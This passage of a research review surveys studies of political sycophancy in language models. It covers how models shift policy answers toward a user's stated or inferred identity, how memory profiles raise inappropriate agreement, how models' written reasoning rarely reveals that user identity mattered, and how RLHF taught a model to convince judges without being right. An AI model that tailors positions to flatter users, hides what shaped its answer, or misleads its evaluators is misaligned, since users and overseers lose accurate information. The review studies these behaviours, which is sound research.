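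Software can also add information that the user never typed. An assistant with memory may put a stored profile or earlier conversations before the new question. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues report in *user awareness in frontier models* that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, gives the model a logged-in user's email address. They posed as 280 people, including well-known AI researchers, and asked Claude how confident it was that it would do what it had just said it would do. Its confidence was 1.4 percentage points lower for the well-known AI figures than for ordinary users, and 5 points lower for Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character. These effects were small, and the questions had nothing to do with politics. But the model's written reasoning mentioned who the user was in fewer than 1% of trials, so someone reading it would usually not learn that the user's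 identity had mattered.

### Identity and opinion, varied separately

People often reveal their identity and their opinion together, so it is hard to tell which one a model is responding to. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (Fu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) varied the two independently, using 450 policy dilemmas about the economy, welfare, energy, technology and diplomacy. GPT-4.1 wrote the dilemmas and a short news item for each, with evidence for both sides. In one item, stricter air-quality rules had brought 22% more investment in new renewable energy projects and a 12% rise in manufacturers' compliance costs.

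Thirteen models wrote comments of up to 200 words on the news items. At baseline, a model saw only the news item. In the other conditions, it also saw a description of the user's political group, a first-person opinion about the issue, or both. The descriptions covered nine groups from the Pew Research Center's 2021 typology of the American public, from the "Progressive Left" to "Faith and Flag Conservatives". Three language models then scored each comment's stance from −10 (extreme left) to +10 (extreme right). A comment's shift is the difference between its score and the same model's baseline score.

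All 13 models shifted significantly toward the politics of the user's group, although the user had expressed no view on the issue. Kimi-K2.5 and GLM-4.7 moved the most, by up to 9 points to the right and 7 to the left. Most models also moved toward an opinion the user stated, but different models moved the most in that case. The table gives the gap between each model's shifts for right-leaning and left-leaning cues.

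| Model | Gap with identity only | Gap with opinion only |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 | 15.8 | −5.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.6 | 10.3 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 4.0 | 8.3 |

The negative figure means Kimi-K2.5 moved away from the user's opinion, leaning left when the user argued for the right and right when the user argued for the left. Across all 13 models, the rank correlation between the two gaps was −0.76, where −1 would mean the two rankings were exact opposites. Thirteen models are too few to show that sensitivity to one cue generally protects against the other. But a test that used only stated opinions would have made Kimi-K2.5 look resistant to sycophancy and missed its strong response to identity.

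When users gave both cues, the combined shift was smaller than the sum of the separate ones. The average size of the combined shift ranged from 3.8 to 7.1 points, depending on the model, while the separate shifts added up to between 6.6 and 10.5. The combined shift was usually close to the larger of the two. The cues can repeat each other, since a conservative label already suggests a conservative opinion, but this can't be the whole explanation because Fu and colleagues found the same pattern when the opinion contradicted the label. In the film experiment by Yan and colleagues, two cues together also changed the recommendations 28% to 38% less than the sum of their separate effects.

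The judges also recorded how each comment favored one side. Two of these "bias flags" were particularly sensitive to the cues.

| What the model saw about the user | Treated one position as the only defensible one | Left out one side's facts or arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 18% | 9% |
| Identity | 30% | 20% |
| Opinion | 38% | 28% |
| Both | 49% | 39% |

Identity raised both rates about 60% as much as opinion did. A comment tailored to identity is therefore more likely to look balanced, and a user who hasn't stated an opinion has less reason to suspect that the model is agreeing with one.

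Fu and colleagues also gave five of the models a political persona of their own. The personas changed the models' positions on the issues but barely affected how far a user could shift those positions.

Parts of the setup may have made the shifts larger than they would be in ordinary use. The prompt asked for an opinion and told the model it was writing for a user with the given background, which could be read as a request to tailor the comment. The group descriptions also covered the group's politics, so they gave the model more information than "I'm a conservative" would. The users, their opinions and the news were all synthetic. When people scored 100 of the comments written with both cues, their scores correlated at only 0.63 with the average of the AI judges' scores.

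The study may also understate what happens in longer conversations, since each model gave only one reply. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) cites evidence that sustained argument over several turns produces two to three times as much sycophancy as a direct question.

### From a label to a position

To tailor its position to an identity cue, a model has to fill in what people with that identity usually think about the question. Fu and colleagues call this step a stereotype, meaning a statistical guess about a person based on a group. The guess need not involve hostility and may be accurate on average. Text about American politics, for example, contains plenty of evidence that conservatives tend to oppose higher taxes on the wealthy.

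If 70% of conservatives oppose a particular tax, an answer that assumes opposition will suit seven in ten conservative users and be wrong for the other three. Knowing more about conservatives as a group would not help those three. They would have to state their own opinion, and the model would have to give it more weight than the "conservative" label.

When a user described as one of Pew's "Committed Conservatives" expressed a left-leaning opinion, Kimi-K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B still shifted to the right, by 6.9 and 6.8 points. The exact sizes are uncertain because the AI judges agreed less with one another when the prompt included both the user's description and opinion. Still, arguing against an opinion the user has just expressed would do little to please them, so this behavior looks more like a learned association between a label and a kind of text than an effort to please the user.

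A more extreme label also didn't always produce a larger shift. Faith and Flag Conservatives are furthest to the right in the typology, but six of the 13 models moved 1.2 to 4 points less for them than for Committed Conservatives. In some of these comments, the model analyzed the group instead of writing for one of its members.

Models may not need a stereotype for people with a public record. If a model recognizes a senator's name, it may have information on how she voted on the tax being discussed. For almost everyone else, it has only group labels and whatever the user has revealed in conversation.

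### Mirroring in two weeks of real use

In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) tested whether ordinary conversations reveal enough for a model to mirror someone's politics. They recruited 38 American college students, 17 liberal, 10 moderate and 11 conservative. For two weeks, the students used a website running GPT 4.1 Mini for questions they would normally ask a chatbot. The website kept each student's messages in one continuous conversation. The students sent an average of 90 messages each, on topics including schoolwork, cooking, travel and health.

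The researchers then asked two models to explain one policy the US government could adopt on each of ten topics, including taxes, abortion and immigration. For each topic, a model answered once with the student's conversation history and once without it. The students saw both answers in random order and rated, on a four-point scale, how similar each was to their own political views. They also read each model's guess at their politics and rated its accuracy.

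Having the conversation history brought the answers significantly closer to the students' views only when the model had guessed those views correctly. On average, it did not bring them significantly closer. A "very accurate" guess was associated with answers about 0.4 points closer to the student's views for Claude Sonnet 4, and 0.25 points closer for GPT 4.1 Mini, than when the model made no guess. Students considered Claude's description of their politics accurate in 45% of cases and GPT 4.1 Mini's in 71%.

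This fits the idea that a model has to work out a user's position before it can mirror that position. But the researchers did not control what the students talked about, so students whose politics were easy to guess may have differed in other ways, such as by discussing politics more. GPT 4.1 Mini's answers also averaged 3.22 out of 4 even without the history, so they had limited room to move closer to the students' views.

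The students rated the two answers differently 48% of the time, but the average rating barely changed. So some answers written with the history must have seemed further from the student's views. Conversation history can make a model's political answers less consistent without making them more agreeable.

### What a stored profile adds

The same study found larger effects in personal advice. The researchers adapted ten posts from a Reddit forum, all by people whom the forum's members had judged to be in the wrong. They counted how often a model's answer failed to suggest that the user had done anything wrong. They added either a student's full conversation history or a short memory profile that a model had extracted from it. The last two columns show the change in percentage points.

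| Model | No added context | With conversation history | With memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | no significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |

For three of the five models, a profile summarizing the user had a much larger effect on agreeableness than the conversations it was based on. But the profile came with an instruction to personalize the answer, and Jain and colleagues suggest that such instructions may matter more than the facts about the user. Adding unrelated conversations with no information about the user also made some models more agreeable, by 15 points for Llama 4 Scout and 9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In MIT EECS's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*, Jain says this suggests that a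 conversation's length may sometimes matter more than its content.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues separated some of these influences in a larger experiment with synthetic users. They wrote 3,298 messages, each designed to draw agreement from a particular invented person, and gave them to 14 models. Adding a one-paragraph profile of that person directly before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points on average, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of a different person made little difference.

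The messages already contained the user's claim, so the 6.97-point increase came from adding the profile. The mismatched profile had a weak effect, which suggests that the increase depended on the profile fitting the claim. A claim may seem more reasonable, or harder to challenge, when it matches the user's profile.

A matching profile had less effect when other text came between it and the user's message. Without a profile, about 32,000 tokens (words and pieces of words) of unrelated science, mathematics and programming questions lowered inappropriate agreement by 1.45 points. With the matching profile placed before those questions, the rate was 2.42 points above the baseline, so the profile added 3.87 points. The drop caused by the unrelated questions contrasts with Jain and colleagues' finding that unrelated conversations made some models more agreeable. The two studies used different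 models, material and kinds of question, so either result may hold only under certain conditions.

Even without a profile, a long personal conversation with an invented user raised inappropriate agreement by 1.7 to 2.55 points, including when someone else sent the final message. Models may become somewhat more accommodating after a personal conversation, whoever it was with. Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe their experiment as a stress test with explicit profiles, and real memories are often sparser and less accurate. Still, the size of the effect gives developers a reason to consider limiting when a model can see a profile.

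### Adviser or debating partner

Information about a user doesn't always make a model agree more. Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, compared nine models' answers with and without a description of the user. The users were synthetic, with randomly drawn ages, jobs, education and personality traits, and the descriptions did not include their politics. Another language model then compared each pair of answers, so a 50% split would mean the description had no effect.

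When the models gave personal advice, the personalized answer was more emotionally validating in 66% of comparisons but more accepting of the user's view of the problem in only 27%. The models often used the user's traits to suggest a different explanation of what was wrong. In the moral disputes from Reddit, personalization made the models gentler but did not change how they assigned blame.

The results were different in debates, where a model first argued for a position and the user then replied, "I strongly disagree with your argument." When a description of the user came before that sentence, the model's response was more open to the user's side in 73% of comparisons. In a check with one model, adding the same amount of neutral text had no effect, while adding only the user's demographic details raised the figure to 84%.

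Kelley and Riedl propose that models reproduce the way people behave in each role. An adviser uses what they know about a client to make a diagnosis, while a peer uses what they know about a friend to preserve common ground. This is plausible, but the experiments don't isolate the effect of the role, because the advice questions and the debates covered different subjects and the researchers measured acceptance of the user's view differently in each. A more direct test would be to ask the model the same tax question twice, once as a request for advice and once as part of an argument.

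Greater openness also didn't always lead a model to give up its position. In ten-round debates, a description of the opponent did not by itself significantly increase how often the model switched sides, but the model switched more often when the opponent's arguments drew on invented personal experience. A user's statement that "this tax closed my father's shop" may therefore persuade a model more than a stored note that the user's father owned a shop.

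The moral disputes came from the same forum as the posts in the study of real students. Kelley and Riedl's random descriptions didn't change how models assigned blame, but profiles drawn from students' own conversations made several models less likely to find fault. Only the students' profiles came with an instruction to use them, which may explain the difference better than the profiles' content does.

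### Representations of the user inside the model

A change in an answer shows that a cue had an effect, but not whether the model inferred anything about the user. Researchers look for such inferences in the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. They often train a *probe*, a simple classifier, to predict something about the user from those numbers.

A probe's accuracy alone doesn't establish that a model represents its users. In 2024, Yida Chen and colleagues trained probes to predict users' age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of a Llama 2 model, with accuracies of 94% to 98%. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reports that a classifier using only the wording of the users' messages, without a language model, did about as well. The Llama 2 model may still have represented its users.

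A model can also contain information about identity and hardly use it. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (Robbani, 2026) asked a small model, Mistral-7B, to predict how different demographic groups would answer survey questions. In parts of the model, groups with similar opinions in real surveys also had similar activations. But replacing the entire identity in the prompt changed the model's predictions by less than 2% of their average error.

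Changing the activations directly is a better test because it can show whether they affect the answer. In the film experiment, Yan and colleagues found that larger differences in activations between the two versions of a conversation often went with larger changes in recommendations. Removing the part of the activations associated with a cue reduced that cue's influence, but only for some models and groups.

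In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) used 190,491 tweets by members of Congress to find a direction in the activations of Llama 3.1 8B that separated Republican from Democratic text. Pushing the activations one way along this direction made the model continue "Medicare for All would" with praise for a fairer system, and pushing them the other way produced "a nightmare for taxpayers." This did not work on every topic, since the model opposed repealing Obamacare whichever way Tam pushed. Because she found the direction in politicians' writing, it may represent the politics of a text rather than those of the person asking.

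The most recent study, *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (Holmov, Huang and colleagues, 2026), tries to capture what a model infers about the user. The researchers used real conversations from a public collection and prompts written to provoke unsafe answers. They asked three small models multiple-choice questions about each user, covering 13 characteristics such as income, education and political orientation. They then computed a summary of 128 numbers from the model's activations after it had read the conversation, inserted it into a copy of the model that hadn't seen the conversation, and adjusted the method until the copy gave similar answers about the user.

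When the researchers edited the summary to push it from one value of a characteristic to another, such as from male to female, Llama 3.1 8B changed its answer about that characteristic 78% of the time. A random push of the same size changed the answer 13% of the time. The edits were not perfectly targeted, because answers about the user's other characteristics also changed 37% of the time. These figures measure only what the model infers about the user, not how far its answers on policy would move.

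Holmov and colleagues also found that probes trained on prompts that began with an explicit cue to the user's identity worked poorly on natural conversations. The probes scored 0.98 or 0.99 on similar prompts, where 1 is perfect, but only about 0.4 on what the models had inferred from natural conversations. A model may therefore represent the statement "I'm a conservative" differently from conservatism it has inferred from several weeks of questions. Most of the experiments described here used announced identities or synthetic conversations, so their results may not fully apply to users who never describe themselves.

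A model's guess about the user can affect its answer even when the guess is wrong. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to a prompt written in English. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) used a tool that translates activations into text. Its output suggested that the model persistently treated the user as a native Russian speaker. The tool sometimes invents details, but this output led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the replies.

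Models also seem to have a default picture of the user. When Holmov and colleagues averaged the summaries from all their conversations, the three models' typical user was male, European, middle-income and apolitical, though the models had high confidence only that he meant no harm. This average partly reflects which conversations were collected, and it may not match a model's description of what an unnamed user wants to hear, which researchers have measured separately.

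## How political answers change with the asker

To test directly whether a model behaves like a political candidate, researchers ask it the same political question as two different people and compare the answers. The model may change its position, telling a progressive that taxes on the wealthy should rise and a conservative that they should not. It may keep its position but change the emphasis, as senators generally did when they tailored their letters on immigration. Or it may decline to take a position with one or both people. The test format limits which of these responses can appear, because a model that has to pick "agree" or "disagree" can't vary its emphasis and has little chance to decline.

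### One survey, different askers

In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Petter Törnberg and Michelle Schimmel varied only the asker's stated identity. They used three question sets that researchers often use to measure models' politics: the 62 statements of the Political Compass Test, 25 questions from Pew's political typology quiz, and 1,540 questions from Pew's American Trends Panel, a series of national surveys. In April 2026 they collected 30,990 responses from GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1.

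The first-round prompts included no information about the asker. The second round repeated the two quizzes and the 500 survey questions that divided Democrats and Republicans most. Some prompts now began, "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." Others began with the same sentence but replaced "conservative Republican" with "progressive Democrat."

For the survey questions, the researchers checked whether each answer was closer to those of Democratic or Republican respondents. Suppose a question has four ordered options. 60% of Democrats choose the first, 20% the second and 10% each of the others, while Republicans show the reverse pattern. A model that picks the first option is 0.7 steps from the average Democratic answer and 2.3 steps from the average Republican one, so its answer counts as closer to Democrats.

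| Stated identity of the asker | Share of the 500 questions answered more like Democrats |
|---|---|
| None | 70% to 77%, depending on the model |
| Progressive Democrat | 85% to 93% |
| Conservative Republican | 14% to 43% |

For a conservative asker, the share fell by 28 to 62 percentage points, and all six models switched from answering mostly like Democrats to mostly like Republicans. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 moved furthest. For a progressive asker, the share rose by only 10 to 17 points. All six models also leaned left on the two quizzes when the prompt named no asker. On the Political Compass, five of them scored right of center for a conservative asker, while GPT-4o moved only from −1.12 to −0.50 on a scale from −2 (left) to 2 (right).

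Models behave similarly in Portuguese. In *LLMs are ideological chameleons*, Soares, de Almeida and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models on 56 pairs of opposing statements about Brazilian politics. Language models wrote the statements, and three other models had to agree on which one in each pair was left-wing. The 21 models then rated every statement from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", giving 47,376 ratings. The system prompt described the user as left-wing or right-wing, or was empty.

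All 21 models moved toward the user's side, and most switched from left-wing to right-wing answers for a right-wing user. They moved most on the economy and public security, and least on corruption and democratic institutions. A model's size did not predict how far it moved. Gemma 3 27B and GPT-5 nano were among the models that moved most, and Llama 3.1 8B moved least.

Llama 3.1 8B's low score may make it seem stable only because it agreed with nearly everything. The researchers placed a model by subtracting its rating of the left-wing statement from its rating of the right-wing one, so a model that agrees with both statements lands near zero whoever is asking. Llama agreed with more than 90% of the statements in every condition.

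In *Artificial intelligence acts as an ‘ideological chameleon’ and may deepen political polarization*, La Banca (2026) wrote that the models' answers left out facts and opinions that conflicted with the user's view. The experiment couldn't show this, because every answer was one of five fixed phrases. The news agency of FAPESP, which funded the study, published the article.

*Framing the Narrative*, by Olivia Macmillan-Scott and colleagues, tested fuller descriptions of the user. Each prompt began with a short biography giving the user's race, gender, age, education and politics, followed by a question from a national election survey. The researchers used 2,700 biographies and got enough usable answers from eight models. On a five-point scale, the gap between the average answers to liberals and conservatives ranged from 0.61 points (Claude Haiku 5.5) to 1.48 points (Qwen 3.6 27B).

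Depending on the model, users' stated politics explained 10% to 37% of the variation that remained after accounting for the other factors. No other characteristic explained more than 2%. These models therefore adjusted much more to what users said about their politics than to what their age or race might suggest.

### Why conservatives seemed to move the models more

Törnberg and Schimmel report that the models' answers shifted eight times as far for a conservative asker as for a progressive one, but that ratio depends heavily on the measure. It compares the average change in distance from Republican respondents (0.081) with that from Democratic ones (0.010). Another analysis in the same paper gives a ratio of about 13 to one, and the shares in the table suggest roughly three to one. When the researchers repeated the test three more times and averaged all four runs, the shift for a progressive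 was zero, so any ratio is meaningless.

A ceiling effect explains much of the difference. A model that answers 75% of questions like a Democrat can rise by only 25 points but fall by 75. Relative to these limits, the two shifts look similar. The progressive label closed roughly 40% to 70% of the gap between the models' starting shares and 100%. The conservative label removed roughly 40% to 80% of their Democratic-leaning answers.

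The distance measure is also limited because Democrats disagree among themselves, so no single answer can match them all. In the four-option example, a model that picks the first option is already as close to Democrats as a single answer can be.

Törnberg and Schimmel also consider a ceiling effect a natural explanation. They contrast it with the idea that training has made models resist conservative cues, and they point out that the models that started furthest left shifted most to the right. The correlation was 0.80, but with only six models, a standard 95% interval runs from about zero to 0.98. Each model's starting position is also used to calculate its shift, which tends to raise the correlation.

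Their significance test has the same limitation. If each model were equally likely to move more for either label, all six would move more for the same one in 2 of 64 possible outcomes. That gives a two-tailed p-value of .031, the smallest this test can produce with six models, however large the difference. The test shows only that all six moved more for the conservative label. The size of the drop for a conservative asker, across 500 questions and repeated runs, is much stronger evidence that the models adapt at all.

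Other studies are mixed on the asymmetry. Most of the 21 models in the Brazilian study also moved further for right-wing users. Grok 4.1, the only one that started on the right, moved further for left-wing users, which is consistent with a ceiling effect. Soares and colleagues warn that their right-wing statements may have been harder to endorse for reasons unrelated to politics. That would make the models look more left-wing at the start and exaggerate their later move to the right.

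Macmillan-Scott and colleagues found the opposite asymmetry. They measured how far each model's answers moved from those it gave a user whose biography was politically neutral, and six of eight models moved more for a liberal than for a conservative. GPT-6 Luna, for example, moved 0.51 points for a liberal and 0.17 for a conservative. Only DeepSeek V4 Flash and Llama 4 Scout moved more for a conservative. The researchers did not select the questions that divided the parties most, which may have left the models more room to move left.

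The studies differ in too many ways for us to tell why their results disagree, but the disagreement is a good reason not to conclude that models generally pander more to conservatives. All three found that models moved toward users on both sides.

### The asker nobody named

A model may infer an asker's politics even when the prompt says nothing about the asker. To test this, Törnberg and Schimmel gave the models the 30 most partisan survey questions and had them name the option the asker wanted to hear before giving their own answer. The models named the option Democrats favored 75% of the time when the prompt didn't identify the asker, 87% when it identified the asker as progressive, and 19% when it identified the asker as conservative.

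In a separate test, the models described the person most likely to be asking, and 94% of the descriptions mentioned a researcher, pollster or similar figure. Törnberg and Schimmel conclude that part of the models' left lean in standard tests may come from tailoring answers to an imagined academic.

The evidence for that last step is weaker. A model told to identify the answer the asker wants to hear may instead name the one it would label correct. The models also placed the imagined asker at 3.9 on average on a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative), close to the midpoint of 4.

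The researchers also tried prompts from "an ordinary American", a retiree and a student doing civics homework. The ordinary American and the retiree each moved the answers to the right by less than a tenth as much as a conservative Republican did, and the student made almost no difference. If the models had leaned left mainly to suit an academic, an ordinary American or a retiree should have removed much of that lean, so most of it seems to have some other source.

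Törnberg and Schimmel say that the lean is real under the standard prompt, but that they can't tell whether it would vanish under a neutral one. Their results still show why a single-prompt test is inadequate. A test using only the standard prompt would have found all six models left-leaning, although they would have given conservative users mostly Republican-leaning answers.

### Answering a conservative or answering as one

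A model could read "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" either as information about the asker or as a request to answer as a conservative would. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) cites earlier studies in which assigning a persona changed the politics of a model's answers. A model that read the sentence as a request would be following an instruction rather than pandering.

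Törnberg and Schimmel offer two arguments against this reading, but neither is conclusive. They first note that the models' reports of what the asker wanted to hear changed with the label. This suggests that the models treated the label as information about the asker, but the test had explicitly told them to think about the asker. They also argue that a model committed to the left should resist an instruction to sound conservative, whereas the most left-leaning models moved most. But models that fully obeyed such an instruction would all end up in about the same place, so those that started furthest left would have moved furthest.

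Other prompts leave less room for role-play. In one, the asker was a researcher studying policy attitudes at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. The prompt didn't request a view "as" anyone, and the answers still moved right, though less far than for a conservative Republican. The Brazilian prompts described the model as "talking to a user" with certain politics, which clearly separates the user from the model, and all 21 models' answers moved. But that description was in the system prompt, where developers put instructions, so a model might take it as a hint to use the information.

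Some of the measured shift is probably role-play, as Törnberg and Schimmel accept, but role-play is unlikely to explain all of it. In a more natural test, users would reveal their views in conversation and then ask for the model's opinion.

### From picking an option to writing an answer

Few people ask a chatbot for multiple-choice answers, so it matters whether those answers predict written ones. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues compared the two with POLI-SHIFT, a set of questions they built on ten disputed topics in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. They tested seven open-weight models (Qwen 3.6 27B, Mistral Large, Llama 4 Scout, Gemma 3 27B, Falcon 3 10B, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Command A) and three closed models (Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite).

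In this part of the study, only the wording of the questions revealed the users' politics. In one version, the user asked whether Britain should give military aid to "the Ukrainian government" after "Russia's unprovoked invasion". In the other, the user referred to "the Kiev regime" and "Russia's special military operation". The ten models either chose from five options or wrote up to 50 words. Three of them, Command A, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 4 Scout, then scored all the written answers on the same scale.

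In both formats, every model moved toward the side whose wording was used. The average difference between the two versions was 0.74 points on the five-point scale. It was largest on Gaza (1.10) and gun control (1.01) and smallest on immigration (0.28), and it hardly varied among the three countries. The next table shows how often changing the wording moved a model from one side of the issue to the other.

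| | Chose an option | Wrote an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Seven open-weight models | 24.0% | 9.8% |
| Three closed models | 7.3% | 1.2% |

Models changed sides much less often when they wrote their answers than when they answered multiple-choice questions. The wording still affected their written answers, but it more often strengthened or weakened support than reversed it. How often they changed sides in writing is uncertain. For the open-weight models, the rate ranged from 7.8% to 20.5% depending on which language model scored the answers. Across all the questions, those models' written and multiple-choice answers fell on the same side about 71% of the time. Multiple choice therefore gives a fair idea of which direction a model will move, but it can exaggerate how often the model changes sides.

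Loaded words also imply claims. "The Kiev regime" implies that the government is illegitimate, so a model that answers differently when a question uses the phrase may partly be answering a different question. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* reports that developers' tests of political bias also tend to vary the slant of the question rather than the identity of the user.

Macmillan-Scott and colleagues also built assumptions into the questions, which usually shifted written answers more than multiple-choice ones. One user asks how immigrants "contribute more in taxes than they receive in public benefits", while another asks how immigration depresses wages. A model that accepts both premises and explains them will give the two users opposite impressions, even though neither asked for its opinion. Under Li and colleagues' rule, leaving such a premise unexamined can count as sycophancy.

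But this is weaker evidence that a model has changed its view of a policy. In the multiple-choice version, models rated separate claims from each side. The open-weight models agreed on average with both sides' claims for about a fifth of the topic-country combinations.

The researchers tested biographies only with multiple-choice questions, so their study doesn't show whether a stated identity has a smaller effect on written answers. In Fu and colleagues' study, written comments shifted when only the user's identity changed, which suggests that the effect isn't caused only by fixed answer options.

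### When the model can decline

Joan Timoneda, a political scientist at Purdue University, held 7,500 scripted conversations for *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* and counted declining to take a side as a separate result. In July 2026 he began testing GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Grok 4.3, Gemma 4 31B, Mistral Small 3.2 and DeepSeek V4 Flash.

In each conversation about abortion, the user sent seven messages. The first four gave opinion cues by explaining the user's view, which varied across conversations from a total ban to no government limits. The user then asked, "So should abortion be legal?" and pressed twice for a direct answer. Two language models classified the answers, and they counted an answer that set out both sides without adopting a view as taking no position.

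The last column below shows each system's lowest and highest average answers across the five kinds of user, on a scale from 0 (abortion should be illegal in all cases) to 10 (abortion should be legal in all cases).

| System | Answers that took no position | Range of average positions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | 4.8 to 8.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | 0.1 to 8.2 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78% | 6.7 to 8.4 |
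| Grok 4.3 | 85% | 0.1 to 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92% | Moderate |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% | None |

GPT-5.5 was the only system that usually took a position, and its position changed with the user. It told strongly liberal users that abortion should be legal in nearly all cases. Its answers to strongly conservative users fell on both sides and in the middle, and averaged out to a compromise.

The other five systems usually took no position. When DeepSeek V4 Flash did take one, it told strong conservatives that abortion should be illegal and everyone else that it should generally be legal. That result is based on only 178 answers, and the conversations in which a system answers may differ from those in which it declines. Timoneda therefore recalculated the results as if all the missing positions had been as unfavorable as possible to his finding. On abortion, only GPT-5.5 still shifted toward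 the user. Under a milder assumption, every system except Claude still did.

A system can also treat users differently by taking a position more often with some than with others. Claude Opus 4.8 took a position in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users and about 3% of its answers to everyone else. The positions it gave those conservatives were sometimes liberal and sometimes conservative, so it wasn't simply telling them what they wanted to hear. But its average position would not have shown the difference in how often it took one.

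Some systems had also shown sympathy before the user asked the question. Timoneda had the judges score the replies to the four messages in which users explained their views. DeepSeek's replies to the fourth message averaged 2.9 for strong conservatives and 6.9 for strong liberals, and Mistral's averaged 3.7 and 8.3. Both systems then took no position in about three-quarters of their answers to the direct question. Users could easily conclude that the assistant agreed with them, even if it never said so when asked. Timoneda added this analysis after planning the study, so the result needs to be replicated.

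The systems' restraint depended on the topic. All six moved toward the user's view on whether pineapple belongs on pizza, but condemned Nazism even to a user who sympathized with it. Timoneda concludes that their restraint on politics is a policy rather than an inability to adapt. The comparison supports this, though such a policy could emerge from training without anyone choosing it.

On climate change, GPT-5.5, Claude, DeepSeek and Mistral gave nearly the same answer to everyone. Gemma took no position in nearly half of its answers to skeptics. Grok 4.3's answers averaged 9.6 out of 10 for agreement with the scientific consensus when users had revealed nothing, but 6.8 for strong skeptics. Most of its answers to skeptics accepted that humans cause warming but played down its seriousness. About a quarter took the skeptics' side outright.

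Models' behavior varied even among contested topics. On Catalan independence, DeepSeek answered most users and shifted toward their views, while Claude took no position in 96% of its answers. A model's behavior on abortion therefore doesn't reliably predict how it would answer the tax question.

### Where each kind of change dominates

Much of the disagreement among these studies comes from the setting.

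| Setting | Usual result | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Political label, fixed options | Changed position | GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek-R1, and most of the 21 models in the Brazilian study |
| Loaded wording, short written answer | Stronger or weaker support, seldom a change of sides | The ten POLI-SHIFT models |
| Conversation about abortion | Changed position | GPT-5.5 |
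| Conversation about abortion | No position taken | Claude Opus 4.8, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemma 4 31B, Grok 4.3, Mistral Small 3.2 |

The biography results are harder to interpret because a gap of 0.61 points on a five-point scale could separate a supporter from an opponent or two answers on the same side. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues did not report how often biographies reversed an answer.

Changes of emphasis are probably more common than these studies suggest, because most reduced each answer to a single number. Timoneda's judges scored only answers that took a position. If an answer gave three paragraphs to one side of the abortion debate and a sentence to the other without taking a position, it would count the same as an evenly balanced one. Fu and colleagues found that models omitted one side's facts or arguments more often once they knew the user's identity, so some of these apparently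 neutral answers may have been tailored too. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) cites research in which tone also varied, with models expressing different sentiment toward public figures when the prompt gave the user's political affiliation.

Fixed answer options can also hide when a model declines to answer. Even after repeated attempts, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave usable answers to only 59% of the biography prompts, and it failed to answer conservatives more often than liberals. The researchers therefore excluded it from the biography analysis. This is sensible when measuring positions, but it removes a case in which the asker's politics affected whether the model answered at all.

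### Changes between releases

A new version of a model can respond to users' politics differently than the previous version did. Timoneda had held the same abortion conversations with Grok 3 in February 2026. When Grok 3 took a position, it shifted toward the user's view on both sides, averaging 9.2 with strong liberals and 1.9 with moderate conservatives. By July, Grok 4.3 still shifted toward conservatives but no longer toward liberals. After the second request for a direct answer, its positions averaged 3.9 with strong liberals and 0.8 with strong conservatives.

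The two versions' overall averages were 5.10 and 4.72, counting answers that took no position as 5. A test that reported only the average would have shown little change. The comparison can't show whether xAI, Grok's developer, intended the shift.

Developers have released newer models since most of these tests, so the figures apply only to the versions tested. Two of the most recent models here, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, showed smaller gaps between their answers to liberal and conservative users than any open-weight model in the same study, but the researchers ran both with reasoning switched off. In Törnberg and Schimmel's test, the two models whose answers shifted most for a conservative user were reasoning models, so Haiku and Luna might show larger gaps with reasoning switched on.

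## Misleading and targeted answers learned from approval

A model can win people's approval by agreeing with them, but also by making an answer seem better supported than it is or by leaving out bad news. To test whether training on approval teaches these behaviors, researchers have trained models in settings where they knew the right answer or controlled what the audience liked.

### Convincing people without being right

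In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether RLHF makes a model's answers more accurate or only more convincing. One model answered two-choice questions about passages averaging about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choices. Another wrote programs to solve difficult problems.

The rewards imitated judges who can't check everything. For the reading questions, the researchers tried one reward model fitted to votes from Chatbot Arena and another fitted to people's judgments of similar arguments. For the programming problems, they rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest tests, because people in a pilot study had checked programs with only a few simple tests of their own.

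People then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which. For the reading questions, 35 people had the passage and three minutes per answer. For the programs, ten students had ten minutes each and could run the code. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

| | Reading, Chatbot Arena reward | Reading, task-specific reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
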